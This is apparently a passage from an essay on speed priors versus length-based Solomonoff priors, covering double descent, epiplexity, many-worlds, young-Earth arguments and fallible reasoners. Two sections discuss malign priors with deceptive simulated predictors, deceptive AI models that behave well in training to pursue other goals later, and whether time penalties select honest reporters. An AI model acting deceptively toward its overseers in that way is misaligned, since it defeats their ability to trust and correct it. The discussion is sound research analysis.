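A penalty on size rules out the table. A penalty on depth also favours the second method here, because even a table needs many layers of gates to find the right entry. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes this point, and the reply is that realistic tasks need deeper circuits than a table does. A penalty on machine steps favours tables most, because a Turing machine with enough built-in instructions can reach the right entry just by reading the input once.

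The same commenter suggests counting the time signals take to travel, so that large tables would be penalized for slowness as well as length. A table with 2^90 entries, packed into a cube, would be 2^30 entries wide, so a signal might have to pass about a billion entries to reach the right one.

Hubinger thinks circuit size is the most promising measure because it is already a kind of description length. Counting machine steps requires a separate penalty on description length, since infinitely many Turing machines finish within any given number of steps, and someone has to choose how to weigh the two penalties. But a circuit needs new gates each time an instruction repeats, so a size penalty counts a thousand repetitions in full, whereas S_Kt adds about 10 bits for them. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, notes that learning the smallest circuit falls short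 on tasks where the running time is much larger than the description length.

Ordinary networks may already have a bias of this kind. Jacot proves that a certain measure of the weights in a residual network, a common design in which each layer adds to the previous layer's output, tracks the size of the smallest circuit for the same task. Minimizing it gives a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that it is not yet clear whether practical training minimizes this measure. For networks with loops, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates the smallest possible weights to program length and leaves time limits to future work. Favoring small weights may therefore penalize every operation in one design but only program length in another.

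### Double descent

Hubinger's empirical argument against speed priors is based on double descent, in which a network's error on new data may fall, then rise, then fall again as engineers enlarge the network. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) reports this for image-recognition networks trained on pictures, 15% of which had wrong labels. The error peaked when the networks were just large enough to fit all the training examples. Larger networks take more computation to run, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data would mean choosing one at the peak.

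A commenter objects that these experiments vary a network's width, the number of units in each layer. The units in a layer work in parallel, so widening the layers hardly changes the number of sequential steps. Hubinger accepts that the argument concerns size, not depth. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth may do little harm.

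The argument is also weak as evidence about size. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a network that fits every example has memorized the mistakes, and a network barely large enough to do that has no spare capacity to do it without hurting its other predictions. A Bayesian with a speed prior doesn't have to fit the data perfectly, and can favour a small program that treats some labels as noise. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) say that double descent should disappear with suitable precautions against overfitting, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

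A bigger network is not always more complex. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) tracks effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in a network's parameter space that the data determine. It rises until the network can fit the data, then falls as the network grows further. The second descent is therefore compatible with a preference for simple hypotheses, as long as simplicity isn't measured by the number of units.

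### The brain as a speed-weighted learner

The brain, which has plentiful memory but slow neurons, may be the best example of a capable learner under a strong time penalty. A person who recognizes a face in half a second has used little more than a hundred sequential neural steps, although vast numbers of neurons may have taken part. Hubinger reasons that if the brain's design acts as a prior over what it can learn, this prior strongly favours speed, yet people still generalize well.

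The brain is evidence that a penalty on depth is compatible with good generalization. It doesn't show that the penalty causes it. Hubinger says it is very unclear how much the brain's other features contribute, and there is no brain with faster neurons to compare it with. People can also get around the limit on depth by repeating steps. Someone who has learned long division, for example, can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough paper and time. The brain argument doesn't conflict with double descent, because the brain is limited in serial steps but very wide.

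### The best model for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study what an observer can learn within a fixed time limit T. They consider every program that can both calculate the probability of the data and produce samples within T steps. The best one minimizes

length of the program + expected log loss on the data

The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining log loss measures how random the data look to that observer. This definition limits computation time instead of penalizing it, and the limit can make the best model shorter or longer than the program that generated the data.

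The best model is shorter for the output of a good pseudorandom generator, because the generator's instructions are almost useless to an observer limited to polynomial time.

A learner charged for computation can end up with a longer program when a simple rule produces complicated patterns. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to the number of its living neighbours. An observer with enough time can apply this rule repeatedly. An observer with less time can learn to recognize shapes such as gliders, which travel across the grid, and learn what happens when they collide. This takes a longer program but less computation than applying the rule.

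Finzi and colleagues found this effect in rule 54, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life whose rule fits in eight bits, though they have not proved that the Game of Life itself behaves this way. They trained some networks to predict a later state directly and others to work through the states in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had found the simple rule.

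A model can also need more instructions than the generator when some of the information the generator used is hidden. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to reason from the clues to the murderer. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed a network only part of the table. The network learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, while the generator never had to estimate anything.

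This strongly supports taking computation time into account when choosing a model to predict with. It also shows why a fast model's success is poor evidence that the world itself is quick to compute. An observer of rule 54 who mistook the best model their computer could run for the truth would believe a long list of laws about gliders and have to give them up after getting a faster computer.

### Programs that try to influence predictions

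Some writers want a time penalty because it excludes programs that simulate whole universes. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Mark Xu argued in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that M gives weight to short programs that simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realize that people elsewhere use M to make decisions. They could work out which part of their universe a short program would read as its output, such as one cell of a grid read at regular intervals, and take control of it. They would send accurate predictions until an important decision came up, then send whatever prediction served their own goals.

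According to Xu, a program needs no extra length to switch from honest to dishonest predictions. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the plan to deceive arises inside the simulation. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe.

The beings could even outweigh an honest simulation of our universe by concentrating on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that these might be as few as one universe in a billion, and one decision in a thousand within it. Ignoring everything else would raise their weight in those cases by a factor of up to a trillion, or about 40 bits.

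A time penalty works against a program whose simulated inhabitants make its predictions, because they must evolve, discover their physics and simulate other universes before they can predict well. But the logarithmic penalty may be too weak. If the program takes a million times as many steps as a direct simulation of our universe, S_Kt penalizes it by only about 20 extra bits, half of the roughly 40-bit advantage that Xu's guesses allow. Canceling that advantage would require about a trillion times as many steps. Xu also says that a universe whose inhabitants act very quickly might still dominate a speed prior.

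If Xu is right, anyone who uses M for forecasting has a practical reason to replace it, but that doesn't make the slow programs less likely to be true. Someone who gives these programs less weight only because their predictions would be dangerous is like a patient who thinks a disease is less likely because the treatment is unpleasant. Lowering their credence would require a further argument that slow programs are less likely to be the source of our observations.

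### Selecting honest AI models

The practical reason is stronger when developers choose which AI model to build, since they are selecting a tool. Hubinger discusses one proposal for getting an AI to report what it knows. Suppose the AI answers questions about a guarded room, and a thief has replaced the camera's picture with a fake. A "direct translator" would report what the AI knows about the theft, while a "human imitator" would work out what a person watching the screen would believe and answer that nothing is wrong. The two give the same answers whenever people can see what is happening, so ordinary training may not distinguish them.

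Paul Christiano and colleagues suggested that a penalty on computation might favour a translator, which can look up what the AI has already worked out, over an imitator, which has to simulate a person's reasoning. Hubinger doubts that this is enough. A very strong penalty favours a lookup table over both, so the penalty has to be combined with a preference for short programs. But a program that translates an advanced AI's knowledge into human terms may be much longer than one that imitates a human, and the extra length could outweigh the time saved.

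A second proposal targets deceptive models, which behave well in training only because they have worked out that this will help them pursue other goals later. A deceptive model has to do the task and also reason about why to do it, which takes extra time. But the extra time could be small. If deception adds 1% to the running time, a penalty of one bit per doubling comes to about 0.014 bits, so only a much stronger penalty could make a difference. Hubinger adds that a model with memory can store the conclusion that it should behave well and look it up instead of deriving it each time.

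A fast model may also solve problems by searching for other programs and running what it finds. The quickest search stops at whatever program is easiest to find, rather than the fastest program, which may take a long time to find. The easiest program to find will often be a simple one, and Hubinger thinks simple programs of this kind are likely to be deceptive. The developers' time penalty would then have selected the search but not the program that makes the decisions.

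Despite these doubts, Hubinger thinks that some preference for speed would probably make AI safer, though perhaps less capable. Developers can accept that tradeoff without any view about how much computation the universe requires. Their penalty applies to the steps the AI itself takes, so the AI could still give high credence to a world that takes very long to compute, as long as it can reason about that world without simulating it.

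## The objection that truth is indifferent to computing costs

Developers can prefer a fast AI model because they are choosing a tool. A credence is supposed to track what is true, and critics of speed priors think that a time penalty confuses the two. Their objection runs as follows:

1. How confident someone should be in a hypothesis depends only on considerations that bear on whether it is true.
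2. The labour of working out what a hypothesis predicts has no bearing on whether it is true.
3. So this labour should not lower anyone's confidence in the hypothesis.

Astronomy illustrates the second premise. Newton's law of gravity gives the orbit of a single planet around a star in a few lines of algebra, whereas finding the orbits of three stars of similar mass generally takes a long numerical calculation. Nobody concludes from this that triple stars are rarer.

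The premise assumes that the reasoner makes no mistakes in long derivations, an assumption the next section drops. It is also about the reasoner's own computation, not the time needed to generate the world. If Schmidhuber's argument is right, generation time bears on which hypotheses are true, so the objection applies to any time penalty not based on such a factual claim.

### Counting code

In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett (2018) builds the objection into Occam's razor by stating that we should prefer the most economical hypothesis even if a long and complicated chain of deductions connects it to what we observe. Einstein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly thought science aims to deduce as many facts as possible from as few axioms as possible, with no limit on the length of the deductions.

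In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky argues that a hypothesis written as a program should lose credence for the bits in its code, but not for the memory it uses while running. If we think of a theory as a recipe sent to a friend, only the length of the message counts, however much mental work the friend must do to follow it.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that an extra bit of code creates mutually exclusive alternatives, while an extra step of running time does not. A program's fiftieth bit, for example, is either 0 or 1. The two versions must divide the probability available to programs with the same first forty-nine bits, so each extra bit halves the average probability per program.

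This explains why longer programs must get less weight on average, and why nothing similar forces us to give slower programs less weight. It doesn't show that a time penalty is incoherent. Someone who thinks the machine running the world might stop at any moment also divides probability among exclusive alternatives, the possible stopping times. But they need a reason to believe in such a machine.

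Yudkowsky also points out that some astronomers invoked Occam's razor against the idea that the faint smudges called nebulae were distant galaxies, because it implied vastly more stars. They were wrong, and the universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought. A rule that treated every such enlargement as improbable would have made poor predictions.

The history of astronomy is strong evidence against a time penalty that grows in proportion to the number of objects or steps, and weak evidence against a logarithmic one. If a universe with a hundred billion galaxies takes a hundred billion times as many steps to compute as a universe with one, the logarithmic penalty in S_Kt is only 37 bits larger, which a modest amount of astronomical data can outweigh.

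Sometimes no data can distinguish between two hypotheses. Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any further signal from reaching us. We would observe the same things whether it then vanished or flew on. Anyone who prefers the hypothesis with fewer objects must conclude that it vanishes, but someone who prefers shorter code will reject that hypothesis because it needs an extra law to make the ship vanish.

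Under a speed prior, whether we should believe in anything beyond our horizon depends on how much is there. If calculating that region takes 99.9% of the steps, deleting it reduces the penalty by about 10 bits, which is probably less than the instruction to delete it would add. If the region needs 10^1000 times as many steps as everything else, deleting it saves more than 3,300 bits, and someone who accepts the speed prior would probably conclude that the region does not exist. That conclusion rests entirely on computation time, which, according to the objection, has no bearing on what is true.

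### Many worlds and collapse

In the interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, the shorter theory needs the longer calculation. According to the equations of quantum mechanics, an electron that meets a barrier with two slits passes through both, in a state called a superposition. Someone who checks finds it at only one slit. Collapse theories explain this by adding a rule that all the alternatives but one disappear at some point during a measurement. The many-worlds interpretation has no such rule. Instead, the observer joins the superposition, and each outcome continues in its own branch, with a version of the observer who has seen it. The branches then practically stop affecting one another, through a process called decoherence.

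Yudkowsky argues that many-worlds is simpler because it uses the same equation everywhere. The number of worlds doesn't count against it, since the equation generates them and nobody has to list them. The computation needed to simulate quantum mechanics grows exponentially with the size of the system on any interpretation, but many-worlds requires more because a collapse program can stop calculating the branches that disappear.

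Suppose the collapse rule adds 500 bits to the program and keeps every group of entangled particles smaller than a few hundred. M then favours many-worlds by 500 bits. S_Kt, with time measured on a classical computer, favours collapse by a far larger margin, because tracking every amplitude of the matter in the visible universe carries the penalty of about 10^90 bits mentioned earlier. A quantum computer doesn't have to list the amplitudes, so if it is the reference machine, S_Kt probably favours many-worlds too. Two people with the same evidence and the same formula could therefore disagree about whether other branches exist because they measured time on different machines.

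The 500-bit figure is only an illustration, and the real difference in length may be smaller. To reproduce what one observer sees, a collapse program needs about one bit per two-way measurement to specify which outcome survives, and a many-worlds program needs about as many to specify the observer's branch. The many-worlds program also needs some rule for choosing branches with the right frequencies. Yudkowsky mentions this as an open question, and the bits needed for the rule could reduce the difference in length.

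The LessWrong reply *A note on the description complexity of physical theories* objects that it is meaningless to compare the complexity of many-worlds with that of the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, which includes collapse. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that look different but always make the same predictions, and it would be absurd to give one a higher prior than the other. The reply proposes measuring a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest program that makes the same testable predictions. By that standard, many-worlds and Copenhagen are one hypothesis and have equal complexity.

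The reply's author later called it "horribly confused on some levels", and commenters pointed out that the two theories can make different predictions. In one thought experiment, a quantum computer simulates a person who learns which slit an electron went through, thinks about it for a while, and then has the memory erased by running the computation backwards. If many-worlds is right, the electron should still produce an interference pattern (the striped arrangement of hits that shows it went through both slits), but if the observation caused a collapse, it should not. The experiment is far beyond present technology, but a prior that favours collapse because it takes less computation also favours the prediction that no interference will appear.

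One can doubt many-worlds for reasons other than the amount of computation it requires. Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, agrees that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics and does not violate Occam's razor. But Aaronson gives only about even odds that quantum mechanics holds for everyday objects and the gravity of the whole universe, since physicists have never tested it at those scales. One proposed experiment would look for interference between two slightly different gravitational fields, and if no interference appeared, that result alone could undo the case for parallel worlds. Aaronson had also bet $100,000 that the laws of physics allow large quantum computers, so the doubt about many-worlds clearly doesn't come from a belief that nature avoids large computations.

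### An old Earth and a young one

The objection would be more damaging if a time penalty made people reject well-established history. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world in working order, with rings in the first trees for years that never happened and fossils of animals that never lived. A program for such a world doesn't have to compute billions of years of history, so one might expect a speed prior to favour it.

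The logarithm prevents this in most cases. The table shows how many bits of penalty a program avoids under S_Kt by starting late. The first two rows assume that each year takes the same number of steps, and the third uses Lloyd's estimate for the history of the universe.

| What the program skips | Penalty avoided | The same number of bits as text |
|---|---|---|
| All but the last 6,000 years of Earth's 4.5 billion | 20 bits | 2 or 3 letters |
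| All but the last five minutes | 49 bits | 6 letters |
| All 10^120 operations in the universe's history | 399 bits | 50 letters |

A late start therefore has the advantage only if the program can specify the whole starting state, fossils included, with at most that many extra bits. Fifty letters of text are too few to describe even one trilobite. Changing the reference machine makes little difference, since even a machine that squares every running time only doubles the figures. S_Fast counts each extra bit of program twice, so it favours the long history even more strongly.

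Some of the detail in a fossil bed doesn't count against a young Earth, however. The trilobites that were buried, and their locations, depended on chance, so a program that simulates the long history may have to specify those accidents too. But it needs no further instructions to produce the matches in the evidence, such as the same sequence of species in rocks on different continents. A young-Earth program can either list these matches one by one, which takes many bits, or calculate the missing past and copy out the results, which saves no time.

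Bennett's theory of logical depth makes this comparison precise. His *Complexity in the Universe* considers all the programs that produce some object, weighted by length as in M. The object is "t deep with b bits confidence" if programs that finish within t steps have less than 2^-b of the total weight. We can then reject a quick origin as confidently as the claim that a fair coin came up tails b times in a row. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett describes the b bits as ad hoc assumptions that every quick explanation must contain.

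If the slow programs take 2^k times as many steps as the fast ones, the speed prior S_Kt improves the odds of the fast ones by a factor of at most about 2^k. The long history therefore remains more probable if b is greater than k. For the young Earth, k is about 20, and even for a program that skips the universe's entire history, it is at most 399.

Nobody can calculate b for the Earth. Bennett notes that proving an object deep requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced it faster, which is hard even for mathematical objects. Two cells from the same animal share at least a hundred million bits of accidental genetic detail, but this figure isn't b, because a fast program can specify the detail once and copy it. Bennett still judges a fossil plausible only as the product of a long evolution, and the test allows for a large error in b.

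Evidence of age isn't always evidence of a long calculation. An old rock's age can be worked out from its proportions of isotopes, which are variants of chemical elements. But a short formula gives these proportions directly, so Bennett does not call the rock deep. A speed prior would be most likely to favor a late start in a world made only of such rocks, because the program would need only the formula and an instruction to use it. Even then, the prior would favor a creation 6,000 years ago only if the instruction fit into about 20 bits.

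M also gives less weight to some extremely long histories. A program that simulates a world up to the present has to specify when the present is, and Bennett points out that this number can take many bits. Naming one year out of 4.5 billion takes only about 32 bits. But a closed system that has been in equilibrium for an exponentially long time may have a true history so long that stating its length takes as many bits as writing out its present state. M then gives the true history no more weight than a program that just prints the state. M therefore already includes something like a logarithmic time penalty whenever the date is hard to describe, and a speed prior adds another.

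A speed prior also limits how long a history a small piece of evidence can support. A program that prints a 1,000-bit record verbatim needs little more than 1,000 bits and very little time, so under S_Kt the record can't make a history of much more than 2^1000 steps credible. Bennett's measure doesn't fix how much computation each bit of evidence can support. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, a microscopic fossil can validate an evolutionary process of any length. The two approaches agree about Earth's history, since 2^1000 far exceeds any estimate of the number of steps it took.

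### What an unbounded reasoner can gain or lose

The objection can also be made mathematically, by comparing how well M and S_Kt predict when computation time is ignored. S_Kt divides each program's weight in M by its running time, which is at least 1, so M(x) is never smaller than S_Kt(x). Total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the data, so M's loss is never greater than S_Kt's.

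This comparison is unfair to S_Kt, whose total weight shrinks as the strings get longer. Rescaling its two predictions at every step so that they add up to 1 corrects for this, and the rescaled prior can beat M. Suppose only the earlier programs A (shorter but slow) and B (longer but quick) are left, and they disagree about the next digit. M gives A 2^20 times as much weight as B, while S_Kt gives B 2^10 times as much weight as A. If B is right, M loses 20 bits and S_Kt almost nothing, whereas if A is right, S_Kt loses 10 bits and M almost nothing.

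Gains like this can't keep accumulating, because M already includes the rescaled speed prior among its hypotheses. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt is computable, so the rescaled version is too. One can therefore build a decoder of the kind described earlier that turns coin flips into digits with exactly these probabilities. If its instructions take c bits, a fraction 2^-c of all sequences of coin flips begin with them, so M(x) is at least 2^-c times the rescaled prior's probability for x. This means the rescaled speed prior can beat M by at most c bits in total, over any amount of data.

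The comparison above is an instance of a well-established general property, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls multiplicative dominance and uses as the basis for M's convergence results. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives from it a fixed bound on M's expected excess log loss for any computable source. The comparison follows when the rescaled speed prior replaces the source, and it holds for every individual string as well as on average.

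Conversely, if most of M's weight for x comes from programs that run for at most t steps, the speed prior loses at most about log t bits more than M. This is 40 bits for a trillion steps and 399 bits for Lloyd's estimate of the number of steps in the universe's history. Across all possible worlds, the extra loss has no limit. The rescaled speed prior loses at least one bit per digit on a sequence built to defeat it, as in Putnam's argument, while M's total loss is at most the length of the program that builds the sequence.

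Even when the source takes little time to compute, the known guarantee for S_Kt is weaker than M's, because it allows the extra log loss to grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the guarantee for S_Kt.

An unbounded reasoner who ignores running time thus risks a limited loss if reality is quick to compute, while one who penalizes it risks an unlimited loss if reality is slow to compute. But the limited loss may not be small. Bennett estimates that programming one simple universal computer to imitate another typically takes a few thousand bits, and c could well be of that size. Under the theorem, the speed prior could then gain up to a few thousand bits in a world that is quick to compute, and would lose at most a few hundred in a world with a history like ours. The asymmetry is therefore decisive only for worlds that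 take far longer to compute than ours seems to.

The theorem also does not show which world to expect. In the example with A and B, S_Kt has the lower expected loss for anyone whose credence in B is above about one third. An undecided reasoner can give half their credence to each prior and lose at most one bit more than the better of the two. To favour the speed prior beyond that, they would need grounds for thinking that reality takes little computation to produce.

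### Whether a prior can be mistaken

A defender of speed priors can reply that no evidence determines a prior, so nobody's prior is simply wrong. Even Solomonoff's method does not settle which prior to use, since, as Neth stresses, there are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, one for each reference machine. If a person may start from any of these, it is hard to see why S_Kt should be ruled out.

Philosophical work on accuracy supports part of this reply. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed judging credences by how close they come to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. He proved, under fairly general conditions on how to measure closeness, that if someone's credences violate the laws of probability, some other set of credences is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

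Suppose a semimeasure assigns 0.3 to the next digit being 0 and 0.6 to its being 1. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives one third and two thirds, which reduces the log loss by 0.15 bits whichever digit appears. Accuracy is therefore a reason to rescale both M and S_Kt.

In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), Richard Pettigrew treats accuracy as the only fundamental source of a credence's value and tries to derive the other rules for credences from it. This is a rigorous form of the objection's first premise. A credence's accuracy score depends only on the credence and the truth, so someone who reaches a credence of 0.9 in a second scores the same as someone who takes a year to reach it.

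But the same approach gives no reason to reject S_Kt. Once rescaled, S_Kt obeys the laws of probability, so no rival is more accurate in every possible world. Under log loss, every coherent reasoner also expects their own credences to be the most accurate. Someone who trusts M is almost certain that program A is right and expects to lose about 10 bits by switching to S_Kt, while someone who trusts S_Kt is almost certain that program B is right and expects to lose about 20 bits by switching to M.

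Choosing between priors on grounds of accuracy therefore requires a further principle, such as a view about risk. Pettigrew shows that a person who wants the best possible worst case should spread their credence evenly over the possibilities. If the possibilities are all the strings of n binary digits, the next digit always has a probability of one half of being 1, however regular the earlier digits were. A reasoner this cautious never learns from the earlier digits, so extreme caution supports neither M nor S_Kt.

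The reply thus shows that a person with a time penalty need not be irrational, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt one. It also doesn't help a person whose credences follow M but who adopts S_Kt for convenience, because they would expect the change to make their credences less accurate.

### Whether length is any better than time

Defenders of a time penalty can also apply the objection to length penalties. Short theories are easier for people to write down, remember and teach, but that doesn't make them true. If convenience doesn't justify penalizing hypotheses for their computation time, it shouldn't justify penalizing them for their length either.

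Program length isn't a good measure of human convenience, though. People find an angry god easier to think about than Maxwell's equations, but the equations have a shorter program, so M gives them more weight. A length penalty also has a basis unrelated to convenience. There are infinitely many programs, and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so beyond some length all of them must have very small weights. A reasoner can meet this requirement without penalizing running time.

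The requirement is weaker than M's defenders might like, since weights need not halve with every bit, and a particular short program need not have more weight than a particular long one. One could give a million-bit program a weight of one half and divide the rest among the others. M's exact weights come from imagining a machine that reads fair coin flips, and the choice of machine is partly conventional. The defender of a time penalty is right that length has no proven connection with truth, but this is at most a reason to doubt M as well, and it doesn't show that running time is connected with truth.

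### Whose computing costs count

A better defence is that the objection misdescribes speed priors. S_Kt counts steps on a reference machine, not the computing time the reasoner uses. A person with a laptop and a person with a supercomputer have the same prior if they use the same reference machine, so neither is treating a hypothesis as improbable because it is inconvenient for them to compute.

This answers the charge of wishful thinking but also removes the practical motive for the penalty. A program may take few steps on the reference machine and still take a particular reasoner a lot of work to evaluate, or the reverse. If the steps don't measure the reasoner's own work, the reason for counting them has to be a fact about the world, as it is in Schmidhuber's argument.

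A defender could accept that the penalty reflects the burden of computation on the reasoner, and measure steps on the reasoner's own computer. Under S_Kt, buying a computer that runs every program a thousand times as fast would then leave the odds between hypotheses unchanged, because every weight would rise by the same factor. But replacing a classical computer with a large quantum one would make quantum theories much faster to compute, so the reasoner would have to become more confident that other branches of the universe exist. It is hard to regard this change in confidence as a response to evidence, since the reasoner might have known all along that such machines work and could have bought one without observing anything new about physics.

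### Practical reasons for belief

Someone could defend a penalty based on how much computing the reasoner must do by denying the objection's first premise and holding that practical benefits can be reasons for belief. In an 1877 essay, the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that an old ship is unsafe. Inspecting and repairing it would be expensive, so the owner suppresses their doubts and sincerely comes to believe that the ship will survive the voyage. Clifford argued that the owner is guilty even if the ship does survive, because they had no right to that belief on the evidence they had. A reasoner who lowers their credence in a hypothesis because investigating it would take a lot of computing is similar to the shipowner.

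William James replied in 1896 that we may let our hopes and needs decide a question when the evidence can't settle it, the choice matters greatly and we can't avoid making it. The choice of a prior seems to fit the first condition well. But a reasoner who lacks the computing power to calculate what a hypothesis predicts is not forced to disbelieve it. They can skip the calculation and leave their credence unchanged.

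Some contemporary philosophers go further than James. Susanna Rinard argued in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that the same considerations bear on what to believe as on what to do, and in the same way. The usual response is that a bribe for believing that the Moon is made of cheese would be a reason to *get* oneself to believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but not a reason to think it true. Philosophers still disagree about whether this distinction is more than verbal.

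Even if Rinard is right, that doesn't justify a speed prior. The practical value of a credence depends on how it will be used. A low credence in a slow hypothesis might save a historian some work but lead an engineer to build an unsafe bridge, so the practical benefits would justify different penalties for different people, and for the same person at different times. S_Kt applies the same penalty of one bit per doubling of computation time, whatever is at stake.

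## Reasoners who make mistakes or cannot finish the calculation

The objection that computation time has no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true assumes a reasoner who can follow a derivation of any length without making a mistake. People do make mistakes, and the third of the original arguments for a time penalty builds on this. A LessWrong post develops the argument by contrasting K-types, who want theories with short assumptions even if deriving the observations from them takes many steps, with T-types, who also want the derivation to be short. According to the post, people should lean towards the T-type if they trust their assumptions more than their inferences.

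### A chance of error at every step

Suppose an argument has M assumptions and N steps of derivation. Each assumption has a chance e of being wrong, each step has a chance d of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The whole argument is then sound with probability

(1 - e)^M × (1 - d)^N

Someone who makes one mistake per thousand steps (d = 0.001) has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a mistake, and about a 0.0045% chance of getting through ten thousand.

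Taking logarithms turns these chances into penalties in bits. At this error rate, each step adds about 0.0014 bits. If e = 0.5, each assumption adds one bit, the same penalty as 693 steps.

If the reasoner never makes a mistake in a derivation, d = 0 and the second factor is 1 for any N, so the time term vanishes. With e = 0.5 and one assumption for every bit of program, the formula then gives 2^-|p|, the weight of a program in the Solomonoff prior M. Setting e to one half makes sense here because each bit has two possible values, though it would be an alarmingly high error rate for real assumptions.

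The model does support a penalty for long derivations, but that penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the penalty in the speed prior S_Kt grows with the logarithm of that number.

| Steps | Penalty at one error per thousand steps | Penalty under S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 bits | 10 bits |
| 10,000 | 14 bits | 13 bits |
| 1 million | 1,443 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 billion bits | 40 bits |

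Changing the error rate doesn't make the error model's penalties match those of S_Kt. With one mistake in about 36 billion steps, the penalty for a trillion steps would be 40 bits, as in S_Kt, but the penalty for a thousand steps would be practically zero instead of S_Kt's 10 bits. So we can't use fallibility to justify S_Kt, or use the theorems about S_Kt to justify the error model.

Uncertainty about one's own error rate could justify almost exactly S_Kt's penalty, but only for someone with no experience of their own reasoning. If every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of getting N steps right is 1/(N+1), by the calculation that supported Schmidhuber's rule for a machine that might break down. After a million steps without a mistake, the same calculation gives a 99.9% chance of getting the next thousand right, and the penalty for those thousand steps falls from about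 10 bits to 0.0014.

The model also differs from S_Kt in counting the reasoner's steps rather than the program's. A program can be slow to run even though its output is easy to predict from its code. If somebody does have to run a slow program, the relevant error rate is the computer's. At one error in 10^18 steps, running a trillion steps would add only about a millionth of a bit to the penalty.

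### What a mistake puts in doubt

The formula gives the probability that an *argument* is sound, which is different from the probability that a theory is true. If a derivation contains a mistake, the theory may not predict what the reasoner thinks it predicts, but it may still be true.

In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used Newton's law of gravity to calculate how fast the Moon's elliptical orbit should turn, and got about half the observed rate. He proposed adding a term to the law. Two years later he carried the calculation further and found that his approximation had caused the discrepancy and that Newton's law needed no extra term.

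An example shows how much a possible mistake should matter. Suppose a theory implies the value of a decimal digit that an experiment will reveal, and a thousand-step derivation gives a 7. The derivation has a 37% chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, the reasoner has no idea which digit the theory predicts. The reasoner should then set the probability of a 7, given the theory, at 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.1, or about 0.43.

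If the experiment shows a 7, the theory gets 1.2 bits less credit than it would if the derivation were certain. With a ten-thousand-step derivation, it gets 3.3 bits less. More steps can't increase this penalty, because 3.3 bits is the whole difference between predicting the digit with certainty and having no idea what it will be. The error model, by contrast, subtracts 14 bits at ten thousand steps, and its penalty grows without limit as steps are added. For longer data the cap is higher, but it still depends on how well the reasoner could have guessed the theory's predictions without the derivation.

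Suppose the experiment shows a 3. A reasoner who never made mistakes would reject the theory. After a thousand-step derivation, a fallible reasoner should still give the 3 a probability of about 0.063 if the theory is true, so the result favors a rival that treats all ten digits as equally likely by only 0.7 bits. After a ten-step derivation, it would favor the rival by 6.6 bits. A long derivation makes a theory harder to refute as well as harder to confirm, whereas a time penalty in the prior always counts against the slow theory.

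### When the theory depends on the derivation

A reasoner can doubt the derivation without doubting the theory, as long as there are other reasons to give the theory some credence. Newton's law, for example, could be stated in a sentence and had already explained the orbits of the planets. But if the derivation is the only reason to believe its conclusion, a reasoner who doubts the derivation should doubt the conclusion too.

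The LessWrong post gives an example of this kind. One could urge people to donate to a malaria charity by deriving the advice, through many steps, from the principle of maximizing expected utility, or one could simply assume that people should give to charities that save many lives and point to this one. Here the conclusion is the advice itself, and anyone who doubts the long derivation has less reason to follow it. But their credence in the advice should fall only to what it would be without the argument. If mathematicians thought a conjecture 80% likely before someone published a long proof, finding a gap in the proof would normally return them to about 80%, not to zero.

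People can also go wrong by searching for theories that fit a result they already know. Suppose exactly one of a thousand equally plausible theories is correct, and mistakes in derivation make 1% of the wrong ones appear to fit the result. About ten wrong theories will then appear to fit along with the right one, so an apparent fit raises a theory's credence from one in a thousand to about one in eleven, instead of to near certainty. Longer derivations offer more opportunities for such mistakes, which is a good reason to trust their apparent fits less, but no reason to lower the theories' prior credences.

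### What checking does to the penalty

People can lower their error rate by checking their work. Suppose each check independently catches 90% of the remaining mistakes. One check reduces the error rate from one in a thousand steps to one in ten thousand, and raises the chance of getting ten thousand steps right from 0.0045% to 37%. A second check raises that chance to 90%. For a trillion-step derivation, reaching 90% takes ten checks.

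The number of checks therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A reasoner can remove most of a penalty of 1.4 billion bits by going through the derivation eleven times instead of once. After that, this reason for doubting the result shrinks to the small chance that a mistake went undetected.

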